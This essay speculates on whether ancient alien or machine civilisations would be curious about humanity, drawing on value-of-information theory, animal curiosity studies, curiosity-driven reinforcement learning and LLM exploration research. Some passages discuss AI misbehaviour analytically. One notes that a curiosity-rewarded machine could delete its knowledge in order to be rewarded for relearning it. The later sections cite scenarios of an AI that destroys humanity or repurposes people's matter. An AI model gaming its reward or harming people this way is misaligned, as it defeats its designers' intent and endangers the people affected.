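*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that people have when they notice a gap in what they know or understand. The feeling is intense but soon passes, it makes people impulsive, and getting the answer tends to disappoint them. Someone halfway through a detective novel may stay up until three in the morning to find out who did it, and then feel let down by the ending.

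People notice a gap in their knowledge more easily when they know most of what surrounds it. In Loewenstein's example, someone who knows the capitals of three American states thinks of herself as knowing three, while someone who knows 47 thinks of herself as missing three. If old machines were curious in this way, their knowledge could make them *more* interested in us. A civilisation with records of 9,999 of the 10,000 young civilisations in its galaxy might go to a lot of trouble to learn about the last one.

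Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, distinguish curiosity from the desire for information that helps with decisions and from the desire to dwell on good news and ignore bad news. A civilisation with a similar dislike of bad news might deliberately avoid learning about us. If it hated to think about suffering, it might not want to know what happens in our slaughterhouses, however curious it was about other things.

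These descriptions are of human beings, and a machine might feel nothing similar. Decision theory applies more widely, to any agent that has goals and is uncertain about the world.

### When is information worth having?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideally rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose the agent must choose one of several acts Aⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true, and let uᵢⱼ be how good the result of Aⱼ would be if Hᵢ were true. If the agent chooses straight away, the best it can expect is

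maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

If it first makes an observation with possible results Eₖ, it can pick the best act for each result, so it can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

Looking before acting never lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it finds and do what it would have done anyway. Looking raises expected utility unless the same act would be best whatever the agent found.

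Humans have reached this idea several times. Torsell writes that Frank Ramsey proved something similar in a note he never published, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954. If Minsky is right that growing minds come across simple and useful ideas first, an old civilisation probably knows it too.

Good assumed that the evidence is free and that the agent can put an exact probability on each possibility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how such agents should choose. A civilisation that had never met another might be able to say only that the chance of trouble from us was between 1% and 60%.

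Gathering evidence usually takes resources, so an agent also needs to know how much the evidence is worth. The engineer Ronald Howard worked this out in *Information Value Theory* (1966) by imagining a clairvoyant who sells true answers. In his example, a company bidding for a contract doesn't know what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. With the figures he chose, the company should pay 27 times as much to learn its rivals' lowest bid as to learn its own costs.

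### The same goals at different ages

Suppose a civilisation notices a younger one that might become a rival. If the younger one does become a rival and the older one hasn't prepared, the older one will lose 100 units of whatever it values. Preparing would prevent this loss but use up 10 units. Preparing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of rivalry is above 10%.

Suppose two established civilisations have exactly the same goals. One is fairly young, has met few others, and puts the chance at 5%. It won't prepare, because it loses only 5 on average by doing nothing. If it could learn the truth first, it would prepare only in the 5% of cases where it needed to, and its average loss would fall to 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 4.5 to it.

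The other civilisation is far older and has seen a thousand young civilisations. None became a rival, so it estimates a 0.1% chance that a new one will. (Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary rival and one imaginary harmless civilisation to the record, gives 1 in 1,002.) Its average loss from doing nothing is 0.1. Knowing whether the new civilisation will become a rival would reduce that loss to 0.01, so perfect information is worth 0.09.

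If watching us takes 1 unit of resources, the younger civilisation will watch and the older one won't. The two differ only in experience, so the older one's indifference to us need not be a sign of alien goals.

Information is worth most when the agent is least sure what to do:

| Chance of rivalry | Average cost without looking | Average cost after learning the truth | Value of perfect information |
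|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If watching us takes 1 unit of resources, it is worthwhile when the chance that we are dangerous is between about 1.1% and 90%. A civilisation that was almost certain we were dangerous would prepare without studying us.

Real observations are imperfect, which matters more to the older civilisation. Suppose watching detects 80% of future rivals but also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless civilisations. An alarm would raise the younger civilisation's estimate of the chance that it faces a future rival from 5% to about 30%, enough to make it prepare, and watching would be worth 2.65. The same alarm would raise the older civilisation's estimate from 0.1% to only about 0.8%. It still wouldn't prepare, so it would gain nothing by watching, even if watching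 used no resources.

These figures are invented, and with others the older civilisation would watch us. If it stood to lose 10,000 by ignoring a rival, perfect information would be worth almost 10 to it, even at a 0.1% chance. If it already had telescopes pointing in every direction, it might lose only 0.01 by watching us. The calculation also assumes that it is neutral about risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that for agents who aren't, analysts measure the value of information by the gain in expected utility or by the most the agent should pay for it. A very cautious civilisation might give up more than 0.09 to be sure about us.

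The older civilisation's confidence also depends on having seen many similar cases. If civilisations are rare, a billion-year-old one may have met no others before us, and it would then be at least as uncertain as the younger one.

### Exploring and exploiting

The rivalry example involves one decision. Over a long life, an agent also has to balance trying things it knows little about (exploring) against sticking with the best thing it has found (exploiting). In the textbook version, the agent faces a row of levers that give different rewards, and it doesn't have time to pull them all.

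Suppose one lever always pays 5, while an untested lever has a 10% chance of paying 10 every time and a 90% chance of never paying anything. An agent should try the untested lever if it has more than nine pulls left, and otherwise stay with the one it knows. More remaining pulls favour trying the new lever because the agent can use a good one for the rest of the game but give up on a bad one after a single pull.

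A civilisation that expects to last another billion years has more reason to explore than a human does, because it would have much longer to use what it discovered. But it has probably also tried most of its options already. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an extreme case, a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy on trying every plausible kind. Once further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found and never try another.

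Such a mind would be curious for only part of its life. If it found us in its first million years, it might examine us for anything relevant to cheesecake, but a billion years later it would have no reason to.

This assumes that the levers' payouts don't change. If they do, the agent has to recheck the levers from time to time. Young civilisations change quickly, so an explorer who visited Earth 100,000 years ago and never returned would have missed agriculture, writing and radio.

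### Learning progress and accuracy

Since the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed building a curiosity drive into machines by rewarding them for learning progress. The machine predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward whenever its predictions improve. If its error rate on a subject falls from 40% to 30%, for example, it might receive 10 points. It receives nothing for a subject it already predicts perfectly, or for static on a television screen, which it can never learn to predict.

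This kind of curiosity fades as the machine learns. As long as the subject doesn't change, the total reward equals the total fall in the error rate, so a machine that starts at 40% can't earn more than 40 points. A machine that had already studied a thousand young civilisations might start with an error rate of 2% on ours, and would earn more by studying almost anything else. We could regain its attention by doing something new, since it would then have more to learn. It could also delete what it knew about us and be rewarded for learning it again, unless its designers had penalised forgetting.

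Other agents might care about having accurate beliefs rather than improving them. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) separates this epistemic value of evidence from its practical value. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between an agent's probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. An agent that gives us a 5% chance of becoming a rival has an expected inaccuracy of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If the older civilisation puts the chance at 0.1%, its expected inaccuracy is about 0.001, so it has little accuracy to gain on this question.

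An old civilisation that knows of a thousand harmless civilisations may have good evidence that the next one will be harmless, but it would still have poor evidence about what that civilisation's music sounds like. How much it would want to know about us therefore depends heavily on which questions it cares about.

### Would an incurious mind want to be curious?

Some people expect any advanced mind to love discovery because knowledge is so useful. Facts often turn out to matter in ways nobody foresaw, so a mind that investigated only what looked useful would miss them. On this argument, an intelligent machine that didn't love discovery would notice the problem and change itself so that it did.

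Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this overlooks other ways to learn. They agree that an advanced mind must seek out new information, as curiosity leads humans to do, but argue that it could do so by calculating the value of that information, without taking pleasure in learning.

They consider the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a complete surprise. A person might dig up an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity and find treasure. But people aren't equally curious about everything. They will rush to find out what is squawking in the bathroom, but they don't wonder why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution shaped these reactions according to what tended to be useful. A machine could study past lucky discoveries and adopt a policy with the same effect, such as always investigating squawks and digging up odd patches of dirt when digging takes little effort.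 It could also improve the policy much faster than evolution could.

Human curiosity is not a very good guide to what is worth knowing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people once thought an angry Thor was a great explanation for lightning, while the far more useful mathematical explanation often bores students today.

A machine that already investigates whatever is worth investigating has no obvious reason to start enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding that enjoyment to taking a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and it might make them worse if they spent their time opening and closing the door instead of shopping.

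The promise of pleasure wouldn't tempt a machine that didn't already act for the sake of pleasure. A machine that wanted only to make titanium cubes would turn down happiness, even if it knew it would be glad of the change afterwards, because accepting would mean making fewer cubes.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that every advanced mind would *acquire* a love of discovery. It is less convincing as a prediction that advanced minds will calculate the value of information, because the calculation takes time, sometimes more than simply looking. A mind with limited resources might do better with a built-in tendency to look at anything unfamiliar. Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but they expect AIs to investigate at first by some method that is neither calculation nor human curiosity. An old civilisation might have something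 that looks like curiosity from the outside, yet find nothing about us that triggers it.

### Minds that start out curious

The builders of a machine civilisation might have given it a love of discovery, or the machines might descend from living beings who had one. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that starts with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

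But the cube maker's reasoning also gives such a mind a reason to refuse. A mind that wants discoveries for their own sake can predict that it would make fewer of them if it investigated only what was useful.

Whether a machine civilisation would refuse to give up its curiosity depends on how it regards that curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a drive from the mental machinery that approves of it. Humans mostly feel curious and are also glad that they do. A machine that had the drive without the approval might be glad to lose its curiosity, as a smoker would be glad to lose a craving.

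Inherited curiosity might therefore last a very long time, but it needn't extend to us. A civilisation could be fascinated by the rotation of pulsars and have no interest in other intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI whose makers rewarded it for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, but they think these would very probably differ from human curiosity.

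Competition could also gradually eliminate curiosity. Unlike the machine that can put off its symphonies, one that is curious about young civilisations can't wait millions of years to begin, because they may be gone by then. It has to use some resources now, which puts it at a small disadvantage against rivals that don't. It could keep the disadvantage small by using few resources to record us and studying the records later. A civilisation without rivals wouldn't face this pressure.

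### A few enthusiasts

Sobkowicz (2012), in *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?*, expects an old civilisation to get bored with the universe. He imagines a million-year-old civilisation that discovered everything there was to discover in its first 100,000 years. After that, only its own society would be rich and changeable enough to hold its interest, and it would watch the outside world mainly for security. The paper is dated April 1st and suggests that stories of alien abductions might come from real encounters, so it may be a joke. Even if the argument is serious, a civilisation that still finds its own society interesting should find other societies worth studying too.

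Sobkowicz also points out that in a civilisation of many billions of individuals, a few would have unusual interests. Some might be willing to travel hundreds of light years and lose touch with everyone at home. If one member in a billion cared about Earth, a civilisation of a trillion would have a thousand members who did. Similarly, a small number of people spend their careers studying moss, which most people never think about.

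Schneider asks readers whether they would cross the universe to meet an ant. In a civilisation of many separate minds, it matters more whether *anyone* would go, since a few eccentrics might make the trip even if most members had no interest. If the whole civilisation is one mind, there may be no such eccentrics.

### What could we still offer?

Schneider also asks what we could offer superintelligent aliens. One old answer is knowledge. Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, argued that nuclear fusion could power travel between stars at a tenth of the speed of light. They concluded that the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. If it is colonised, we need to explain why nobody has made open contact with us.

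Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues (2005), in *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation*, draw on Kuiper and Morris's suggestion that aliens might travel to increase their knowledge rather than to colonise and dominate. On this view, if aliens interfered before we could understand where they came from and how far ahead they were, they would end our own development. (Deardorff and colleagues also argue that some UFOs may be alien craft, which doesn't follow from this.) Robert Freitas similarly argues in his 1979 book *Xenology* that the purpose of contact is to increase the total information of the living universe, so aliens should avoid hindering the learning of those they contact.

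We are very unlikely to discover a law of physics before a civilisation a billion years older than ours, but only we can produce our own history, including our languages, religions and mistakes. If that civilisation told us everything it knew, it would lose the chance to see what we would have done without it.

This explains why a curious civilisation might keep quiet, but it gives no reason to think that a civilisation would be curious. An agent that values information only for its usefulness would still need a use for our history. Trade might provide one, even for a machine with no curiosity. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that an AI that had destroyed humanity might keep a record of Earth and sell a copy to distant aliens.

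We could also be useful as evidence about other civilisations. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) mentions the idea that we interest alien anthropologists or historians as an example of a developing civilisation. Our usefulness would depend on how many other examples they have.

Suppose the old civilisation in the rivalry example had seen only ten young civilisations, none of which became a rival. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one will become a rival is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, which is too low to justify preparing. If we were the eleventh and became a rival, the estimate for the twelfth would rise to 2 in 13, or 15.4%, and the old civilisation would start preparing against every young civilisation it found. If it had seen 10,000 harmless ones before us, our becoming a rival would raise the estimate only from about 0.01%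 to 0.02%, and it still wouldn't prepare.

An old civilisation with enough examples might be able to predict the general course of our history without observing us, but probably not the details. Wolfram argues from programs such as rule 30 that many processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to go through all of them. If human history is like this, a civilisation that wanted to know what we would do next century would have to simulate us or wait and see. Simulating us would require knowing the state of the Earth in enormous detail, and small errors could grow as they do in weather forecasts.

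Watching might be much easier. Centauri Dreams' *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015) points out that an observer that lived long enough might see the whole of civilisation develop on Earth, which has taken about ten thousand years. For a billion-year-old observer, that is the same share of its life as about seven hours is for an 80-year-old.

Unpredictability alone doesn't make us worth watching. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers in a distant country, but few people without a ticket look them up. A civilisation would also need to have something at stake, or to enjoy histories it couldn't have worked out for itself. If it did, great age wouldn't weaken its interest, because however many civilisations it had already studied, it would still have to observe ours to learn our history.

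### Would an interested civilisation treat us well?

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that found us interesting would not necessarily treat us well. If it wanted fascinating minds, it could use our matter to build more fascinating ones. If it valued us as historical relics, it might preserve our brains in amber or keep a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged. It might also occasionally run copies of us in a controlled setting.

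They are writing about an AI that comes to power on Earth, and some of this applies less well to a civilisation far away. The matter in our planet is a tiny fraction of what such a civilisation could reach, so it would lose very little by leaving us alone. If it wanted to know how civilisations develop on their own, minds it had built would also be a poor substitute for us, because its own choices would have shaped them.

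Curiosity about us would give the civilisation a reason not to disturb us while it is still learning from us, but no reason to help us, just as a biologist studying how wild ant colonies fight does not separate them.

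## How curiosity varies in animals and AI systems

Animals and AI systems are the only non-human minds whose curiosity we can test. Experiments on them can show what makes one mind more curious than another, though not what a billion-year-old machine would want. In animals, the obvious candidates are ancestry, way of life and safety. If ancestry matters most, a machine's curiosity might depend mainly on who built it. If way of life and safety matter more, its present circumstances could predict its curiosity better than its origins do.

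Biologists usually study curiosity by putting something unfamiliar near an animal and recording what it does. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity* distinguishes neophilia (attraction to new things), neophobia (aversion to them) and exploration (how intensely and in how many ways the animal investigates). These are easy to confuse because a crow that stays away from a new toy may be frightened or just uninterested. According to the review *To know or not to know?*, psychologists have lacked a unified definition of curiosity and can't ask animals, as they can people, whether they feel curious.

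### Zoo animals and birds

Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges published the classic comparison, *Curiosity in Zoo Animals*, in 1966. As Improbable Research recounts in *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015), they gave animals of more than 100 species wooden blocks, steel chains, dowels, rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of white paper, roughly scaled to the animal's size. They tested more than 200 animals, and carnivores and primates investigated the objects more than herbivores did. *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment* relates these differences to the species' ecology. This is plausible, since carnivores have to find prey that hides, while grazers don't have to search for hidden food. But carnivores are also related to one another, as are primates, so shared ancestry could explain the result too.

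The study also averaged only about two animals per species, so one bold individual could make its whole species look curious. In *Curious creatures*, Hall, Melfi and colleagues (2018) later tested larger groups of fewer species, including 12 Barbary sheep and 10 little penguins, to find out whether new objects are a suitable test of curiosity.

Research on birds better separates the effects of ancestry from those of way of life. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, combined tests of 1,439 birds from 136 species. They timed how long each bird took to touch familiar food with a new object beside it, then subtracted the time it took without the object. Differences between species accounted for about 39% of the variation in this delay.

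The researchers then estimated the effects of diet, migration and other factors, allowing for how closely the species are related. The delay fell by about 62 seconds for each extra type of food in a species' diet. Birds that stay in one area hesitated about 136 seconds less than migrants, although the plausible range is 6 to 275 seconds. A strange object may be riskier for migrants because they pass through many places too briefly to get to know them.

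Related species with different ways of life therefore differ in how wary they are. It is less clear whether the way of life causes the wariness or the wariness causes the way of life. One hypothesis that Miller and colleagues tested is that wariness keeps a species from trying new foods and so helps make it a specialist.

If the pattern extended to machines, which is very uncertain, a civilisation that lived entirely on starlight would, like the bird with one type of food, have little practical reason to try anything new. The study also measured wariness, and a wary animal can still be curious. A cat, for example, may watch a new vacuum cleaner from across the room for an hour.

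### Orangutans in zoos and in the wild

Comparing members of one species removes most differences in ancestry. Damerius, Graber and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, gave 61 orangutans five tests of how they responded to new things. Orangutans that humans had cared for, and those that lived with other orangutans, were more curious. Of the factors they examined, only curiosity predicted how well the animals solved problems. Because curiosity is "strikingly rare" in wild orangutans, the researchers describe it as an artefact of captivity, a potential that the species expresses only under special conditions.

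Observations of everyday behaviour support this. Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, recorded about 12,000 occasions on which 51 Sumatran orangutans explored objects. The zoo animals explored more often and used 123 different exploratory actions, compared with 63 in the wild. They also used more actions on each occasion, even with natural objects available in both places. But a typical occasion lasted about 30 seconds in both settings, and actions that occurred in both first appeared at similar ages.

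Zoo orangutans don't have to look for food, and they spend more time than wild ones on the ground, where they don't need their hands to hold on to branches. A machine civilisation with plenty of energy and no enemies might be in a similar position. On this evidence, its curiosity could lie dormant through a dangerous period and return once it was safe.

But curiosity may depend less on safety than on familiarity with humans and their artefacts. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* compared captive monkeys with wild ones, some used to people and some not. The captive monkeys and the wild ones used to people responded more positively to unfamiliar items, although all the wild monkeys faced similar risks. The study concludes that this familiarity made more difference than danger or lack of time.

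Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, reached a similar conclusion with 103 captive orangutans. They first scored how each orangutan reacted to an unfamiliar human, then left it alone with an apparatus containing honey that it could extract with tools. Orangutans that were more interested in the human explored the apparatus in more ways. The variety of their exploration explained 27% of the differences in success, while the time spent exploring explained only 9%.

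An orangutan's interest in the human didn't predict how quickly it touched new food or a new toy, which is evidence against the objection that bold orangutans approach both strangers and puzzles. Young orangutans in the wild learn what is worth exploring from their mothers and other experienced orangutans, and the researchers suggest that humans take over this role. If other minds awaken curiosity in a social species, a civilisation that had been a single mind for a billion years might lack that stimulus.

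Laumer and colleagues also found that wild orangutans explored most often at two to three years old and less after that. Human infants show a similar peak at about two. Zoo orangutans had no clear peak and continued to explore more than wild ones into adulthood. In both settings, older animals used more actions each time they explored. The decline in orangutans' curiosity with age therefore depends partly on their circumstances. But orangutans live for decades, and natural selection has shaped them to learn while young and breed later, so the data can't show what would happen to curiosity after a million years in a mind that never had a childhood.

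### Octopuses

Birds, monkeys and orangutans are all vertebrates, so they inherited the basic plan of their brains from a common ancestor. Octopuses are molluscs. Their lineage separated from ours about 670 million years ago, according to Toomey's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play*.

Toomey describes an experiment in the 1990s by Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson, who gave eight giant Pacific octopuses floating pill bottles in ten half-hour trials. All eight investigated the bottles with their arms or mouths. Two went further, and one of them repeatedly squirted water at a bottle, sending it to the far end of the tank, where the current carried it back to her. Anderson watched her do this sixteen times before he telephoned Mather to say, "She's bouncing the ball!"

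In *When do octopuses play?* (2006), nine of 14 common octopuses showed play-like behaviour with Lego objects over a week. They did this mostly between the third and sixth days, after they had explored the objects and become used to them, and their level of hunger made no significant difference. According to the study, octopuses and vertebrates are highly unlikely to have inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor, which might not have had the mental capacity for it.

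*Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) describes nine octopuses, three of which learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube with a shrimp inside. Each of the three ate its shrimp, then released the floating cap into the current and caught it again, more than five times in a row. The other six never had a loose cap to play with. The three that played were also often active in the daytime and sought out their handlers, so they may have been unusually curious.

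It is surprising that octopuses play. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Valence* explains that biologists usually link play to a sheltered youth with energy to spare and to practice for adult social roles, and octopuses are not social. But they do eat many kinds of prey. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Temporality* describes how they search places likely to hold prey, then return to a place after a success or switch to another after a failure. An animal that feeds this way has a lot to gain from learning what things do.

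Curiosity can also be dangerous. Aristotle thought octopuses were stupid because they would come out to examine whatever a fisherman offered them, and so were caught and eaten. If curiosity evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates despite such risks, it is probably very useful to some kinds of animal. This modestly supports Minsky's view that different minds arrive at the same solutions.

This evidence is only modest because two lineages are a very small sample, and researchers chose octopuses partly because they already seemed curious. Clams are much closer relatives of octopuses than we are, but they mostly sit and filter food from the water, which gives them little use for curiosity. Octopuses and vertebrates also evolved on the same planet, where both had to find food, avoid predators and reproduce. Their separate evolution suggests that curiosity helps clever animals with varied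 diets, but it doesn't show whether a machine that could calculate the value of information would need curiosity too. All these octopuses were also in captivity, which can bring out curiosity that is rare in the wild, as it does in orangutans.

### Agents that seek surprise

In AI systems, engineers can create a curiosity drive directly and observe what it does. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and rewarded them only for surprise. The agent sees a screen *x*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ, and tries to predict a simplified description φ of the next screen. Its reward is

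*r*ₜ = −log *p*(φ(*x*ₜ₊₁) | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it was certain of the outcome and right, it earns nothing. The less likely it thought the outcome, the more it earns. (In practice, the researchers used the squared error of the prediction.)

The agents never saw the score, but one version still scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear. Losing brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so it learns to avoid losing. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

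Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in Atari games because designers make players see new things as they progress. In some games, such as Atlantis, the curious agent did worse than a random one. Nobody designed the universe to reward exploration in this way, so a simple drive for surprise may be less useful outside a game than the Atari results suggest.

The same drive has a well-known weakness called the noisy TV problem. Suppose a television has 32 channels, and pressing a button switches to one of them at random. Even an agent that understands the television perfectly can give each channel a probability of only 1/32, so every press rewards it with log₂ 32, or 5 bits, of surprise. A corridor it has learned to predict gives it no reward, so it has a reason to stay in front of the television for ever.

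Burda and colleagues tested this by putting such a television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, although some eventually learned to reach the reward consistently.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several remedies. Schmidhuber rewarded a fall in prediction errors instead of large errors. Another approach rewards surprise only about things the agent can affect, but it fails when the agent can change the TV channel. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a fixed, random network to turn each screen into a list of numbers, and rewarded the agent for its errors in predicting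 them. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so a familiar channel stops being rewarding even if the agent couldn't predict when it would appear. This agent beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game at which most earlier methods had failed.

We would ordinarily call all of these agents curious, but they would behave very differently in front of the television. An ancient machine with the simplest version of the drive might prefer watching radioactive decay to studying human history, because it could never learn to predict the decay. Even if we knew that its builders gave it "curiosity", we could say little about whether it would watch us unless we also knew exactly what they had rewarded.

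### How language models explore

Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing, and their makers don't usually build in a reward for surprise. In Pan, Xie and Wilson's *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), models played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combine them to make new ones. Only about 1.3% of the possible pairs of the game's 720 elements produce anything, so random guessing soon stops working. The table shows how many elements each player found on average in 500 attempts.

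| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

People tended to choose elements that opened up many further combinations, which the researchers call empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most of the models mainly picked elements they had used less often. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave empowerment more weight than people did. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, performed about as well as people.

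Pan and colleagues also examined the larger LLaMA model's internal activity. Signals related to its choice and to how rarely it had used an element were strongest in the first two layers, while the signal for empowerment was strongest in layer 72. They infer that the model decides too early. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a model runs through all its layers before it produces a word, and suppressing the empowerment signal did make the model use empowerment less.

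The game also draws heavily on human ideas. At one point DeepSeek-R1 combined a city with water to try to make a port or harbour, as a person might, but the combination didn't work. Because Little Alchemy 2 is popular, a model's training data may also include lists of solutions. A model's success at the game shows that a machine can explore human concepts well, but it shows much less about how the machine would explore a world that nobody had described to it.

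Other experiments use simple choices between options with uncertain rewards. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), reasoning models explored as deliberately as people when the rewards followed a fixed pattern, but not when the pattern changed over time. An observer with this weakness might form an opinion of us early and fail to check it.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found a similar problem when models had to learn about other agents. In each of 30 runs, a model chose 50 times which of two agents to give a task to. A standard algorithm tried both and then mostly used the better one. The models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, even when it was the worse one.

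Models can also come across something important and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied agents in environments that contained complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about their surroundings. Some agents might instead have avoided the command because they treated it as cheating.

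Training may be part of the cause. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, which gives them little reason to explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B, when free to explore, discovered 28.5% of the important places, objects and states in its environments before further training on tasks, and only 18.8% afterwards. Founders who wanted obedient, efficient workers might therefore unintentionally produce an incurious civilisation.

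But Engländer and colleagues also found that the set-ups that made agents most curious did best on the ordinary versions of the tests, so developers who want capable agents have a reason to make them more curious. Many of the models in these studies are small or out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about what more advanced AI will do. Such a gap can close quickly, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 shows.

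It is also hard to tell whether a model wants to know anything. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) classifies the questions models ask in conversation and finds that reflective and exploratory ones can encourage people to stay curious. This measures how models talk, and a model may ask a good question without caring about the answer. Models' apparent interests also reflect human culture. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared the curiosity models express with questions that people in different countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models came closest to how people in Western countries express curiosity, and extra training narrowed the gap with other cultures by up to half.

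### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine impressive abilities with odd failures. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks as we do. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, whose goals Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we find hard even to understand. But octopuses still have bodies, look for food, and mate. AI systems have no such needs and didn't evolve, so the two philosophers consider them the strangest intelligence we have met.

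An image classifier can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle if someone changes the picture in ways no human would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see, so such errors don't necessarily mean that the system understands nothing. Optical illusions fool humans too, and we don't take that as proof that we lack intelligence.

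A strange mind can still have a motive that we recognise. Mather and Anderson could tell that the octopus bouncing the bottle wasn't trying to eat it or get rid of it, although they couldn't know what bouncing it was like for her. Language models, by contrast, seem familiar. They learned from us how curious people talk, so we risk assuming that they also have our motives. A machine civilisation that learned our languages before contacting us could give the same impression.

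Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the idea that minds fall on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them all would be arbitrary. They develop this argument from Schneider's own criticism of the usual picture, in which AI rises from below human level to far above it.

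This weakens her comparison between humans and ants. An ancient machine could surpass us at almost everything and still have blind spots that we don't, so one answer to her question about what we could offer is that we might notice something it had missed. That answer isn't very reassuring, because a civilisation with a billion years to look for its blind spots could have found most of them, or built other kinds of mind to find them.

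## How people imagine minds unlike their own

Schneider expects very old civilisations to ignore us, and Dick expects them to study us. Neither has observed one, so both predictions rest partly on intuitions about what such minds would be like. Psychologists have tested how people form these intuitions by asking them to invent aliens, remember stories about God and describe chatbots. The experiments help us judge how far to trust our intuitions about an ancient machine, though they can't show what it would want.

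### Animals from other planets

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine, draw and describe animals that might live on a distant planet. Although they could draw anything, most of their animals were symmetrical and had familiar sense organs and limbs, such as eyes and legs. Ward called this structured imagination. He thought people invent a new member of a category by recalling one they already know, usually one that comes to mind easily, and changing some of its features.

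Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, describes a similar task in a writing class in Japan. Of the 25 students who completed it, 88% gave their creature eyes and 72% gave it legs. A few chose more adventurous shapes, including a chocolate bar, though the chocolate bar had eyes, arms and legs.

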